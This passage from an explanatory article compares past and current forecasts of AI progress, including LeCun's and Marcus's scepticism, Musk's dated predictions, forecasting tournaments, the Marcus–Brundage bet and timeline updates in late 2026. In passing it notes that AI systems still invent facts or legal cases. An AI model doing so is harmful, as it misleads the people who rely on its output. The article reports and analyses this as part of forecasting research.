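METR's trend therefore supports forecasts about longer software tasks with clear tests, at least for the next few doublings. It can't be used to predict when models will be good at choosing a research question. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work like this, which is hard to check.

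## How past predictions turned out

When nobody can measure a trend, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Sceptics and optimists about AI have both made predictions whose deadlines have passed. To compare them fairly, we can check what each side predicted, by when, and whether it happened. If a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability *p*, the error is −log₂ *p* bits. Most public predictions don't include a probability, so we can only classify them as right, wrong or too vague to judge.

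### Two sceptics in 2022

In January 2022 LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something a language model would never know. If someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text wouldn't learn it. Within about a year OpenAI's models were giving the right answer, which was enough to refute this prediction.

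Later models may have been trained on online discussions of the example, but that can't explain how well models do on everyday physical questions that nobody had singled out. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained only on text, did much better than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's questions about cause and effect.

LeCun's broader claim has held up better, partly because it is harder to test. In early 2025 he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Developers have since added so much besides scale that no result so far could prove him wrong.

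Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He wrote that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns, because models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His claim about reasoning proved wrong within four months. Forecasters in a contest that began in August 2021 had expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50%. Google achieved it by further training a very large language model on mathematical text, which is close to the approach Marcus thought was nearing diminishing returns.

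In the same contest, image classifiers' resistance to adversarial examples improved more slowly than forecasters expected, so pessimism was more justified about brittleness than about mathematics. Marcus also has a case for pessimism about truthfulness. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), his first example of something people can do and machines struggle with is still "not make stuff up".

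Marcus's article about deep learning hitting a wall gave no date and no score that models would fail to reach, so whether he was right depends on how progress is measured. He can point to OpenAI's pretraining loss, which barely fell between 2023 and 2025, but the abilities of the company's models kept improving, as his critics can note.

### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists tend to give dates, which makes their mistakes easier to find. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet $1 million against this, and that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't reply. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks the prediction "mostly false".

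On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus accuses him of quietly moving the date. Musk's earlier prediction wasn't identical, but it put the goal 20 months away, and the new one, made 28 months later, put it 16 months away, only about four months closer. An older forecast by Musk, that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, is still open. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) offered a bet on that one too.

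Other optimists made more precise predictions. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, during 2025. None did that year. His error was only 1.3 bits on a logarithmic score, and a forecaster who says 60% should be wrong two times in five. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. His prediction also failed, but his definition made it possible to check.

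A prediction with a date and a number can still be vague. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss, presumably because most of the world's programmers were still writing much of their own code. Both verdicts are defensible, since Amodei hadn't made clear whose code he meant.

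By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. This 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate optimists are in general, because the site aims to collect "the loudest public predictions", and people who make loud predictions are probably bolder than most.

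Some detailed forecasts did well. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story in which chatbots become popular and companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiating game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta was already playing as well as the better human players in 2022.

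Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research. The group has since said that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It published the scenario before a METR study found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of the time. The group estimates that the speed-up it had expected for early 2025 arrived late that year.

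### The same questions for everyone

People choose which public predictions to make and which to remember. Tournaments avoid this selection by asking everyone the same questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes on four AI tests, and the errors calculated from those probabilities.

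| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' error | Experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.4 bits | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.8 bits | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Mathematical olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.4 bits | 3.5 bits |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. A forecast of even odds on the olympiad result would have had an error of only 1 bit. The four underestimates are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because better language models raise scores on all four tests. A forecaster who expected slow progress in general would get all four wrong.

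The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the error. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and members of both groups typically did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolation, but not strongly for AI in particular. The Institute explains that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

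Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a review of an earlier AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, published research and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had become much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people from around the start of that year. Most respondents were fairly new to AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

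| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
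| Americans who call computers or technology the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Three members of the AI Futures Project ranked 10th, 16th and 41st among forecasters, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Compared with other forecasters, each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later.

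That last result helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about when general intelligence will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. When a benchmark rises as both expected, neither has much reason to change their mind.

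### A forecast that lasted a month

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added some time in case growth was speeding up.

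By February, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person that long. METR's task set then had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

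Cotra was right that the January forecast was too low, but the February correction may have been too large. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, which is near the top of the January range and less than half the February figure, though horizons this long are hard to measure.

By the summer, mathematics was "clearly well ahead" of the other forecasts Cotra made in January, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), while making videos and handling complicated personal logistics were roughly on track. Several AI systems got full marks at the July olympiad. One forecast, about whether an AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, turned out to be ambiguous even though it was designed to be checked. Agents had answered more than a dozen open questions by then, but some people doubted that they could explain the results well enough to write the papers.

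### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks. Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
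2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within hours.

Two call for professional skill:

5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of working code from a plain description.

The last four are for the very best:

7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
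8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus wins if AI fails more than two of the tasks, so for Brundage to win, AI has to complete at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9 with little or no human help. One reader commented that those three tasks go well beyond what most people mean by AGI.

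If Gary Marcus loses his bet with Miles Brundage about AI, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus could take the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed, and the terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

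In September 2026 Marcus, who is one of the bettors, wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The judges have not yet ruled. The bet's terms are also more generous than his count suggests, because a task passes if it is technically feasible with about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system to do it.

Task 10 looks the closest. It requires converting 20 papers out of 20. In October Claude verified the main results of the 3SUM paper in Lean, but that was one paper, about an algorithm the model itself had found, so it doesn't show that a model could do the same for any 20. Although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, the judges might also have to decide whether a result like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture is worthy of one.

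Marcus and Brundage have changed the rules since they made the bet. They specified that obituaries must match those in *The New York Times*, and they made the mathematics task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it. They had already dropped the physical tasks on Marcus's earlier lists, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Both sides agreed to the changes and published them, so readers can see whom each one helped. This matters because critics of AI are often accused of changing their criteria once AI meets them.

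### What surveys of experts found

Marcus's doubts about scaling were common among researchers in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and 20% were students. Of those who answered the question about scaling, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

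Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. Even if only 31% (about 147 people) had answered the question about AGI, the margin of error would be around seven points, too small to overturn a three-to-one majority. It is harder to know whether people with strong doubts were more likely to answer.

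The AAAI survey question was about a method and gave no date, so fast progress doesn't show that the majority was wrong. It also didn't specify what counted as "current approaches". AAAI published the results six months after OpenAI announced o1, and some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on long chains of thought as a current approach while others considered it new. The answers on reasoning give a better idea of what respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques, which Marcus favours, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

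*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who answer new questions every month, and reports that most of their forecasts predict much less progress than the heads of AI companies do. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of substantially helping to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), but AI did this in 2026.

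The panel forecast AGI again in April and May 2026. The survey defined it as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

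The experts again underestimated near-term progress. Their median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Their error about the next eight months suggests that they assumed too slow a rate of progress, though it doesn't make their date for AGI wrong.

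### Forecasts in late 2026

Some of the shortest AI timelines come from the AI Futures Project. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

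In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The main reason the forecasts later changed was a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under their August models, the chance of this was less than 4%.

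It is reasonable to revise a forecast after such a surprise, but this revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. If Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggested, some of the acceleration won't continue. The group's extrapolations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several relied on figures from Anthropic.

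The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been more cautious, once observing that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

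Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance to an outcome that Lifland and colleagues think likely, that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Past accuracy is little help in choosing between these views. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on short-term questions and how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. The long-term questions were about risk, not the date of AGI, but the 2025 survey found much the same for timelines.

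Marcus still expects current systems to fall short of a long list of human abilities, and his bet will test that at the end of 2027. His most prominent recent claims are about money. Since August 2023 he has warned that AI companies would be unable to keep a lead because their methods are so similar, and that they would cut prices and struggle to make a profit. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that this had happened and pointed to sharp falls in technology shares, including chip maker Nvidia's 29% drop in six months. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have burst.

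He may be right about profits, although the companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even enthusiasts had forecast. But a price war is a sign that several companies can make a similar product, whether good or bad. A collapse in investment could slow AI progress by leaving developers less money for compute, but it wouldn't show that their existing models were less capable.
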